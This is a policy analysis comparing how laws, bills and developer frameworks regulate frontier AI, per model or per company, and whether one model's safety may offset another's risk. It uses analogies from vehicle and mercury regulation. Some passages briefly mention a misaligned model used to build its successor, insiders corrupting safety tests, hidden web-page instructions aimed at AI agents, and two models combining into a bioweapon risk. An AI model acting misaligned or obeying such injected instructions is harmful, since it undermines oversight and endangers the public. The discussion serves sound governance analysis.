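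FRONTIER has changed the most. It grew out of a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in mid-2026 as part of the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The July version tied coverage to a developer's spending on AI research and development, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Duties rose with the developer's size and included model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, as listed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Developers covered by the law would therefore have had to produce some documents about each model and others about the company.

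Trahan revised the bill in December, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent verification organisations would do the evaluations instead of the government.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to a pure per-model rule. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, again with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

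The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, has been called the strongest proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

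SAFE also has the only provision in any of these bills that looks like a cap on a developer as a whole. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would apply no matter how many models the company split them among. But it would limit the speed of development, which is at best a rough proxy for total risk. Most of the bill's measures also would not take effect for 18 months.

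All three bills need someone to do a lot of testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains how a weak evaluator undermines this kind of rule. It marks up a separate proposal for mandatory CAISI testing before release, under which CAISI could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI's staffing would therefore limit how effective the requirement could be. The institute also suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

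A regulator could manage five developers, but each has several models and updates them often. If each model needed approval, the regulator's workload would grow with every release, which would create pressure for an exemption like the EU's "similarly safe" one.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord applies to these companies only because they signed it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

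The accord has four layers. First, a company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and to stop the models from getting into other people's computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that problems get fixed. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

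Only the first layer concerns models, while the other three concern the people and procedures around them. An auditor could find that a company's controls work as designed without judging whether its newest model is safe to release. But the accord also applies to unreleased models, because the controls operate during training.

The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish any work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*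 (2026), that the signatories haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls should monitor. Until they do, two companies could hire auditors to do quite different work and both meet their commitments.

### The developers' own frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved from covering single models towards covering the whole company. Under earlier versions, a model that reached a certain capability needed matching safeguards. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any previous model. The third version, from February 2026, added a risk report every three to six months that covers the company's models together. The August report included an internal model as well as those on sale. Anthropic still publishes a system card with each release, which now explains how the new model affects the assessment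 in the latest risk report.

The policy also has a threshold, not tied to any single model, for how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A framework that tested each model separately would not have covered such a finding.

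The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties its requirements more closely to individual releases. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "High" in any of them needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI presents its evidence in a capabilities report and a safeguards report, and publishes results in the model's system card.

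The trigger in OpenAI's framework works much like the EU exemption. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks, so a new model may not need its own report. A major change in how customers can use an old model, such as letting them train it further, can require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same. The framework also covers some systems that OpenAI uses only internally. It does not call for a report on the combined risk of everything OpenAI runs.

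The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The company tests its models for signs that they are approaching these levels. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) before an outside launch. For some levels of AI research ability, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. Both the trigger and the assessment concern one model at a time.

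### Outside assessors inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared the staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Because their work is not limited to one release, they can follow a concern from a finished model to an unfinished one, or to how the company makes decisions. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

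METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows some of what a company-wide examination can cover. Using internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. No single model's system card could have supported that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

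OpenAI divides the work among four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A risk outside all the agreed scopes might get no attention. Both companies set up these arrangements voluntarily, and none of the laws in force requires them.

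### The four answers side by side

The developer bears the duty in every case, even where the rule applies to individual models. Under the EU AI Act, the duty falls on the "provider", and under the accord, it falls on each company that signed.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | What is assessed | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | In force; Code voluntary | Model: 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Each model, plus company governance and security | Separately; similar models can share evidence |
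| SB 53 | In force | Model: 10²⁶ operations. Company: $500 million revenue for most duties | Each release, plus company framework and internal use | No method required |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | No method required |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Company research spending, in the July version | Models and company risk management | No offset in the provisions described |
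| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release of an advanced model | Each model | Each needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal or external deployment | Each model, plus the pace of development | Each must meet the standards; possible company-wide bounds |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signature | Mostly the company's controls | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's policy | Company policy | Regular schedule and new releases | All models, then changes with each release | Overall judgment in words |
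| OpenAI's framework | Company policy | Deployment that could reach a new threshold | Each deployment | Separately; safeguards reports can be reused |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Company policy | Model nears a capability level | Each model | Separately |

### Whether one model's safety can offset another's risk

None of the laws in force or company frameworks in the table lets a developer offset a dangerous model with a safe one, whether through credits, a weighted average or any other method. A developer cannot, for example, use Haiku's safety to make up for the danger of Mythos. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the federal bills includes no such provision either. Some provisions resemble offsetting closely enough that a drafter could confuse the two.

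The EU's "similarly safe" exemption is the provision most likely to cause confusion. It lets a developer reuse evidence from a reference model, but the new model must still be about as safe as that model for each risk where the developer claims the exemption. Even if the reference model is far safer than required, the developer can't use that margin to offset a riskier product, as it could under a rule that averaged safety across its models.

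Anthropic's risk reports give several models a single misalignment rating of "low", and nobody outside the company can check how the individual judgments produced it. The August report focuses on Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2, which suggests that its rating follows the riskiest models. That is the safer approach, but it is Anthropic's choice rather than a rule that binds future reports.

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This provision and the EU Code's security exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one both rest on the argument that an additional model matters less when the danger already exists. That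 can be true of one model at a time, but the EU exemption doesn't limit how many models can use it.

The per-model rules have the same gap. Developer B from the earlier example has ten models, each with a 0.4 percent yearly chance of causing a severe harm. If all ten are large enough to count as frontier models, B could file ten accurate model reports in Brussels and publish ten accurate transparency reports in California, and no regulator would require it to calculate the combined yearly chance, which might be 3.9 percent.

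## The argument for regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for regulating the company instead of the model in their 2025 paper on entity-based regulation. Ramakrishnan teaches at Yale Law School. Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) lists his current job as head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which any such law would cover.

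Ball and Ramakrishnan make two proposals. First, the law should cover a developer because of a fact about the company, such as its research budget, rather than a property of one of its models. Second, the developer's legal duties should address everything risky the company does, including activities that have nothing to do with models. They think a law that is triggered by a model's properties but imposes company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step, and California's SB 53 is close to this. They would keep rules on models and uses but give them a smaller role, and they present their position as exploratory.

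### Research spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time, though they accept proxies in general because the law routinely uses them. A compute threshold misses small reasoning models such as o1-mini. As training runs grow, it also covers models no longer near the frontier, so a regulator with few technical staff has to watch more and more companies. Updating the threshold would not fix a measure that had stopped tracking capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly explains that when capability depended mainly on scale, regulators could monitor chips and energy use to see who was scaling up, and could roughly predict what the next model would be able to do.

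Automated research makes it harder to define which models are covered. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model with too little compute to be covered. Should the second model count because a covered model helped design it? What if human researchers did half the work, or the second model goes on to discover a third design? A legislature could answer these questions, but only by writing detailed rules in advance.

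Their sample statute avoids them by covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Companies know what they spend, and the list of companies spending that much changes more slowly than the list of leading models. In *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball explains which companies a spending test should reach. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but intends to release nothing until it has built superintelligence, so a rule tied to products would miss it. Character.AI has popular chatbots but probably spends too little on research to be covered.

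A spending trigger still depends partly on what kind of models a developer is trying to build. The sample text defines the relevant research as work aimed at building models with broad abilities at or above the level of typical human thinking. This definition hardly matters for a company that works only on frontier AI, but a conglomerate that also works on self-driving cars and advertising would have to decide which engineers' salaries count. A dollar threshold also becomes outdated as budgets rise, though probably more slowly than a compute threshold.

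There is also no agreement on the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover a company that spends at least $100 million a year and has spent at least $5 million on one model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) prefers to combine spending with compute. It illustrates its proposal with an invented company whose own lawyers and engineers can work out that the law applies to it.

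### Why a trigger should not depend on finding danger

A law could apply directly to any developer whose model has a dangerous ability, instead of relying on proxies. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They also think such a trigger would discourage testing. If two companies have similar models and only one tests whether its model can help with biological weapons, that company may find a problem and come under the law while the other stays outside it. The public would then know less about these risks, because it relies on developers for much of its information. A spending trigger covers both companies from the start, so the law can require both to test.

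But a covered company still has an incentive to choose weak tests whenever a bad result has consequences. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) classifies the first time a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold as a "critical safety incident", alongside the theft of unreleased weights. A company could choose weak tests to avoid such an incident. No trigger can prevent that, so someone has to examine the tests.

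### Risks that belong to no model

Ball and Ramakrishnan give three examples of failures that a rule about models would miss. In the first, a foreign adversary steals a powerful algorithmic secret and uses it to train models. In the second, a developer fails to vet its new employees, and one of them sabotages the developer's safety-critical systems. In the third, a company secretly abolishes the internal governance body that was supposed to guard against such failures. In each case, every model the company owns could pass every test. A legislature can't easily solve the first problem by listing the dangerous algorithms, because spies would learn from the list what to look for.

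Per-model rules can include security duties, as the EU AI Act's do, and these can protect weights but not a training method the company has not used yet. They are also an odd way to regulate staff vetting, which a company does once for everyone. Developers already have commercial reasons to guard their secrets, but they will probably spend less on security than the public would want, because a theft would lose the company sales but might leave the public facing a hostile government with a frontier model.

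Testing a model can miss weaknesses in how its developer vets customers. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. That averages fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, and each exchange might look harmless. If the accusation is right, the weakness was in how Anthropic checked who was opening accounts, and an evaluator could have tested Claude thoroughly without finding it.

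Failures can also spread from one part of a company to the rest. A developer might use a misaligned model to build its next model or to watch for intruders. An insider who controlled the company's safety tests could corrupt the results for every model.

The policy writer Anton Leicht goes further in *AI Is Not A Product*, arguing that product rules miss both models that companies use only internally and harms that build up across many products. He compares AI with smartphones. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app release was responsible, so stricter product approval would not have helped. But that damage would have come from many companies, so a regulator who examined each company as a whole would have missed it almost as easily as one who examined each phone.

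### Two models that are dangerous only together

In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has two models. The more powerful one is an autonomous agent that can carry out long and complicated tasks, but it has no dangerous non-public data about creating biological threats. The weaker one has some of that data but is much less capable in general. Both models look fairly safe when evaluated, because the agent gives nothing useful when asked for the data and the weaker model fails when asked to carry out a long project. But if the agent can query the weaker model, it gets the data it lacked and can act on it.

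Suppose, for illustration, that two models each have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a severe harm when working alone, but a 2 percent chance when working together. Both pass a per-model limit of 0.5 percent, and their average risk is 0.1 percent. Even the total-risk formula gives only about 0.2 percent, because it combines the models' separate risks and leaves out what they can do together.

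Testing every combination is not realistic, since ten models make 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more. An inspector with access to the whole company could find out which models can call which others and who can use the model with the biological data, then test the few combinations that matter. This is probably the paper's best argument for examining the developer as a whole, because the relevant facts are about how the company has connected its models.

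Developers already sell products made of several models. West Virginia University (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 could fall back to weaker models when its filters detected topics such as biology, so combining models can also make a product safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about teams of dozens or hundreds of small models, each trained with little compute. They also imagine a company using its own model to trade on financial markets, in which case the danger depends partly on the company's trading strategy and staff.

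The example works because one company owns both models, but outsiders can combine models too. Pesce argues in *Turing Police* that people routinely push models past their regulatory tier by fusing them or adding software around them. If a customer connects one developer's agent to a biology model downloaded from elsewhere, inspecting either developer would not reveal the combination. The agent's developer would have to test the agent with the outside tools an attacker might plausibly add, which is a per-model test.

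### Is AI more like banking or medicine?

The United States regulates banks and insurers largely as firms, with requirements that depend on features such as size, but approves drugs one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute this difference to the products. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and once a company has shipped a pill, nothing it does later is likely to make that pill more dangerous. They think AI is much more like banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

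The argument for regulating the developer is right for models that customers reach through the developer's own computers. Ball (2025) reports in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update models' weights almost weekly. Safety also depends on filters and monitoring continuing to work. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters failed to run on contractors' chats, the risk changed even though the weights might not have. Attackers also keep finding new methods, such as hiding instructions in a web page for an AI agent to read. If hundreds of millions of people depend on one system, such an attack could do enormous damage even if the model could never help anyone build a weapon.

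Models whose weights anyone can download are more like pills. The developer cannot recall the copies, and Ball acknowledges that it often can't monitor their use and that people can cheaply remove the safeguards. Almost everything the developer can do to limit misuse must come before release, which is when drug regulators make their most important decision. The banking comparison is therefore little help in deciding how to regulate open-weight models.

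The comparison also makes drug regulation look simpler than it is. A reader commenting in Hyperdimensional's *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical*, a discussion of an essay Ball published in June 2026, points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also audits drug makers' procedures against prescribed manufacturing standards. Reporting systems also track side effects after a drug goes on sale. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves its production, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes. Banking has product rules too, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, such as consumer protection laws for certain financial products. Regulators in all these industries check both the product and the company, so the comparison is better evidence for adding company-wide duties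 than for giving up product approval.

Bank-style supervision also gives officials a lot of discretion. GovAI's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts such discretion only where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify the risk, and supervision could achieve it. The paper concludes that supervision of frontier developers is warranted. An AI supervisor would have a harder job than a bank examiner, though, because banks keep their accounts in money, and nobody has an equivalent unit for catastrophic risk.

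### Splitting a company to stay under the threshold

A group that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research could divide the work among four subsidiaries with $300 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such arrangements. Courts can look behind a shell company to its owners, bankruptcy courts can merge related debtors, and labor and banking law have tests for whether several firms are really one. Because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier, they expect any such attempt to be obvious.

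Ball's draft bill addresses the problem in its definitions by adding together the spending of affiliates. One company counts as controlling another if it has at least 25 percent of the voting interests, can appoint most of the governing body, or otherwise has a controlling influence. The four subsidiaries would count as one developer.

The bill also changes the threshold from $1 billion a year to $1 billion over 36 months, so it would cover a company that spent $340 million a year for three years. But the new version counts only past spending, and a newly covered developer has 120 days to publish its safety framework after its audited accounts first show that it has crossed the threshold. A start-up that raised several billion dollars and spent it quickly could release a leading model before it had to publish anything. The earlier paper's sample text would cover that start-up sooner because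 it also counts planned spending.

Developers could also get around a rule without using subsidiaries. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Under Ball's bill, the most likely kind may be in how companies account for their spending. The bill excludes general overhead that is not primarily for frontier research, so a company near the threshold would have a reason to put as much spending as it could in that category. This wouldn't make any difference for the largest developers, which spend far more than $1 billion.

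### Dangerous models from small developers

A more serious objection is that a company might build a dangerous model without spending much. In his private-governance paper, Ball himself expects any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If that continued, a capability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $10 million two years later, and a company could develop it while staying far below the trigger.

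Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if a developer stayed about four months behind the leading American companies and released its models openly, people defending against attacks would have only those four months to prepare before terrorists and hostile governments had the same capabilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still need special rules, because new kinds of risk are most likely to appear in their models first. If only a few smaller firms had a particular dangerous capability, a second company-based regime might cover them. If many did, governments might consider strict limits on who could possess or use powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would prefer massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit they have no very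 good answer to how such models should be regulated.

A spending trigger cannot be a country's only protection. It works best for risks that appear first at large companies, and it becomes less useful for each capability as that capability gets cheaper.

### Losing the moment of release

A per-model rule gives the regulator a clear point at which to reject a model. If the law only requires a company to behave responsibly all year, the regulator might never have to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to sell.

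Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models they train, store or deploy. Between reports, developers might also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. The law would not have to define what counts as a new model, because the duty would apply whether the developer called its decision a release, an update or a new way of training.

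This gives the government information but no power to stop anything. A legislature could require approval for the same decisions, but it would then have to define a major decision precisely, and many of the difficulties of defining a new model would return.

Governments may intervene even without a settled procedure. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The order came after release and applied to two named models, unlike regular supervision of the whole company.

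Ball criticised the government's approach later that month, arguing that developers recover much of a model's enormous cost in the first few months after release, so every week of delay is expensive (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a good reason to make release decisions quickly and predictably, but it doesn't show that nobody should make them. For open-weight models in particular, no later decision can replace the one made before release.

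### Who would check the company

Ball's private-governance paper proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (being sued for harm) when customers misuse their models. Several bodies would compete, each with its own standards and methods. As *Liability for misuse of models* explains, a developer would need to meet only one body's standards, so it would have an obvious reason to choose a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they do not remove this incentive.

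In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht agrees with Ball's overall vision but sees limits when AI becomes transformative or development moves into a national-security setting, where market incentives matter less. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) questions whether private verifiers would be independent. One difficulty is how to pay them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that Ball advises without pay, took no compensation for auditing Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models. Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits on a larger scale.

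By February 2026, Ball was comparing verification to financial auditing. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he argues that outside experts should check whether developers follow their own published safety policies. He cites the Midas Project's accusation, made within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, that OpenAI had broken SB 53. There was no trusted body to settle the dispute. Ball still opposed binding safety standards because he doubted that officials could design good ones. He also warned that the industry might capture the verifiers or that their work might become box-checking.

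A company that writes the policy it is audited against can pass by writing an easy one. Several readers made this objection to Ball's June essay. One of them notes that Ball had already conceded that this was circular and expected standards to converge with experience. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a more direct solution, in which the federal government sets binding standards for each developer's framework. This would still regulate the developer, but a developer whose policy was too weak could fail.

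Ramakrishnan has also moved towards stronger government involvement. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that tort liability is an inadequate and in some ways "actively perverse" way to govern frontier AI. He calls for government institutions or neutral experts with the power to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. Ball's draft bill, by contrast, states that the tort tradition suits AI better than static regulation or licensing. Ramakrishnan and Ball can agree that the law should apply to large developers and still disagree about how much it should require of them.

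### Why this is not an argument for averaging

Regulating a company as a whole doesn't have to mean judging it by the average risk of its models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan never suggest that a safe model could make up for a dangerous one. An average would be misleading in several of their examples. It would leave out a stolen algorithm, which isn't a model. For the agent and the biology model, the average risk was 0.1 percent, but the risk from combining them was 2 percent. Adding harmless chatbots would lower that average further without making the combination safer.

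The banking comparison could mislead a drafter because bank capital rules add up risks across a whole portfolio, comparing the bank's own funds with a risk-weighted total of its assets. That makes sense for a bank because profits on some loans can cover losses on others. Ball and Ramakrishnan rely instead on the fact that the safety of a bank's product depends on how well the bank is run.

Leicht comes closest to an argument for offsetting. He complains that liability law gives a developer no credit for the people its system has helped. But he is weighing a single AI system's benefits against its own harms, as with a capable tutor that could also help criminals. A legislature could accept that trade-off for Mythos and still refuse to count Haiku's safety in Mythos's favor.

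## When one product's safety can offset another's risk

Letting a company offset harm from one source with reductions at another can make protecting the public cheaper. A guide to emissions trading from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016) gives an example. Three plants each emit 10 tons of a pollutant, and removing a ton costs $80 at the first, $100 at the second and $120 at the third. If each plant has to remove 5 tons, together they spend $1,500. If the first removes 7 tons, the second 5 and the third 3, they remove the same 15 tons for $1,420.

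An AI developer could similarly argue that if making Haiku safer costs much less than making Mythos safer, requiring the more expensive improvement may be wasteful. Whether that is right depends on the kind of harm.

### Four conditions for averaging

Averaging harm across products, or offsetting it in some other way, is sound if four conditions hold:

- Harms add up, so removing some harm from one product lowers the total by the same amount.
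- It doesn't matter which product causes the harm.
- Regulators can measure the harm from every product on one scale.
- No single failure is intolerable, so a company can make up for a bad result elsewhere or later.

EPA's *When Cap and Trade Is Appropriate* lists similar conditions for pollution, including effects over a broad area and emissions that regulators can measure accurately. It doesn't mention intolerable failures, probably because one plant's ordinary emissions are rarely catastrophic by themselves.

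Carbon dioxide from cars meets all four conditions. A litre of petrol produces about 2.3 kilograms of the gas in any engine. C2ES (2020), an American climate policy organisation, explains that greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere and do no local harm. Two cars that burn 10 and 4 litres per 100 kilometres therefore have the same effect on the climate as two that each burn 7, provided all four travel the same distance.

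Fuel economy measurements are imperfect, but their errors are small next to the tenfold ranges in some estimates of AI risk. The National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies for Improving Light-Duty Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2021) describes how laboratory tests overstated fuel economy, which led EPA to propose in 1984 that its public figures be lowered by about 15 percent on average. Individual drivers' results still typically differ from the label by about 21 percent for petrol cars.

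Even for cars, an average limits only the rate at which they burn fuel, so the total can grow if people drive more. It also leaves out harms that fuel use doesn't reflect. The National Academies cite a 1995 comparison in which an electric car with lead-acid batteries released 60 times as much lead per kilometre over its life cycle as a conventional car running on leaded petrol. A carmaker could have improved its fuel average with such cars while adding to lead pollution.

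### Why car law averages fuel but not crash safety

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the same cars both individually and as a fleet. For fuel economy, the U.S. Code's *Title 49* requires the Secretary of Transportation, for whom NHTSA acts, to set standards for the average of the cars a manufacturer makes in a model year. Each standard must be the highest average that manufacturers can feasibly achieve, given technology, cost, the effect of other vehicle standards and the country's need to conserve energy. Congress created the programme in 1975 to reduce energy and oil use, and it makes no difference to national oil consumption which car saves the oil. Even the law's "minimum standard" for domestically made passenger cars is an average.

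Crash safety comes under a different chapter, which began as a 1966 law. The U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2010) defines a safety standard as a "minimum standard" of performance, and it defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, nobody may make for sale, sell or import a new vehicle unless it complies with every applicable safety standard and has a certificate of compliance. A carmaker therefore can't make up for a car that falls short of a crash standard by selling others that exceed it.

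If one car kills ten fewer people a year and another kills ten more, the national total stays the same, so NHTSA could in principle set a fleet average for deaths per billion kilometres. But people riding in the more dangerous car would get nothing from the safety of somebody else's, and a carmaker could offset a deadlier cheap car by improving an expensive one. Although the country has an interest in total crash deaths, as it does in total fuel use, each person also has a claim to a reasonable level of protection from crashes. The statutes don't give this as their reason for treating fuel and crashes differently, but it fits their purposes.

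The crash rules allow some temporary averaging. NHTSA describes a phase-in as a period when a certain percentage of a manufacturer's vehicles must meet a new requirement each year until all of them do. The Federal Register (2026) sets out a four-year phase-in for new requirements on event data recorders, which store what a car was doing just before a crash. The phase-in starts with 25 percent of each manufacturer's applicable vehicles in the year beginning September 2028.

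NHTSA has also let manufacturers earn credits during a phase-in. A 2006 rule raised the top speed of a frontal crash test with dummies the size of a small woman to 56 kilometres an hour, the same speed as the test with dummies the size of an average man. After carmakers petitioned, the agency gave them credits for cars that met the requirement a year early. For a while, these cars could offset late ones, but the late ones still had to meet the previous standard. An AI regulator could phase in a harder safety test the same way without letting any model go untested.

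### The dispute over mercury trading

Mercury from coal-fired power plants is a less clear case than fuel or crashes, because some of it travels far and some lands nearby. In water it can turn into methylmercury, a more toxic form that builds up in fish. People take it in by eating the fish, and it can damage a foetus's developing brain.

In March 2005, the EPA issued the Clean Air Mercury Rule, which capped power plants' mercury emissions nationwide at 38 tons a year from 2010 and 15 tons from 2018. A plant could exceed its share by buying allowances from plants that had cut their emissions more than required. Several states and environmental groups objected that some plants would buy allowances instead of installing controls, leaving "hotspots" of contamination around them. Someone who ate fish from a lake near such a plant would get little benefit from cleaner air a thousand kilometres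 away.

EPA's modelling predicted that the rule would leave no hotspots caused by power plants. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Monitoring Needed to Assess Impact of EPA's Clean Air Mercury Rule* (2006) found that this conclusion depended on uncertain emissions data, an imperfect model of where mercury lands, and incomplete knowledge of how it reacts in air and water. A new study in eastern Ohio had found significant mercury from local sources. EPA also counted a hotspot only if power plants alone caused unsafe levels in fish, so a lake contaminated by both power plants and a factory might not qualify. The agency agreed that it needed more monitoring, and said its definition would not prevent it from changing the rule later.

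By February 2007, 18 states had already set stricter limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mercury Emissions from Electric Power Plants*. Most of these programmes banned trading with other states, and many also banned it within the state. A model rule by state and local officials would at first have let an owner average across all its existing generating units in a state, but from the end of 2012 only across units at the same plant. Averaging within one plant is much easier to defend, because its units pollute the same lakes.

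The D.C. Circuit's *New Jersey v. E.P.A.* (2008) struck down the mercury trading rule because EPA had skipped a required legal step, not because of hotspots. In 2000, EPA had listed coal- and oil-fired power plants as sources that need strict standards for hazardous pollutants. It removed them from the list in 2005 so that it could use trading instead, but conceded that it had never made the specific findings the Clean Air Act required for removal. The court therefore restored the plants to the list, which invalidated the trading rule because it depended on their removal.

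The court struck down the programme before trading began, so the dispute over hotspots was never resolved. But a low national total would not have been enough for the findings EPA had skipped, because they were about individual plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Mercury Rules* (2008), EPA would have had to find that no plant in the category emitted more than a level that protects public health with an ample margin of safety.

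### Sums and weakest links

The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out a general version of this distinction in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), a study of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. The benefit of some public goods, such as a lighthouse, depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, while the benefit of others depends on the smallest contribution. He imagined a low-lying island on which each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes over the lowest dike and floods everyone, however high the other dikes are.

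If an island's three dikes are 3, 3 and 1 metres high, their average height is about 2.3 metres. Adding a metre to each of the two higher dikes raises the average to 3 metres, but the island still floods when the water passes 1 metre. EPA's argument that trading saves money by moving effort to wherever it is cheapest fails here, because any effort that doesn't go into the lowest dike is wasted.

Someone who wants to misuse AI can try several models and use whichever helps most, so making the others safer doesn't do much good. Accidents may be different. If two models could cause unrelated accidents, cutting the yearly risk from one by half a percentage point would make up for an increase of about half a point in the other.

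Hirshleifer also described goods that depend on the single best effort. If several batteries fire at an incoming missile, one hit is enough. Some defensive uses of AI work this way, because if one model finds a software flaw, fixing it can protect everyone.

### Five harms from AI

These five harms differ in how well they meet the conditions:

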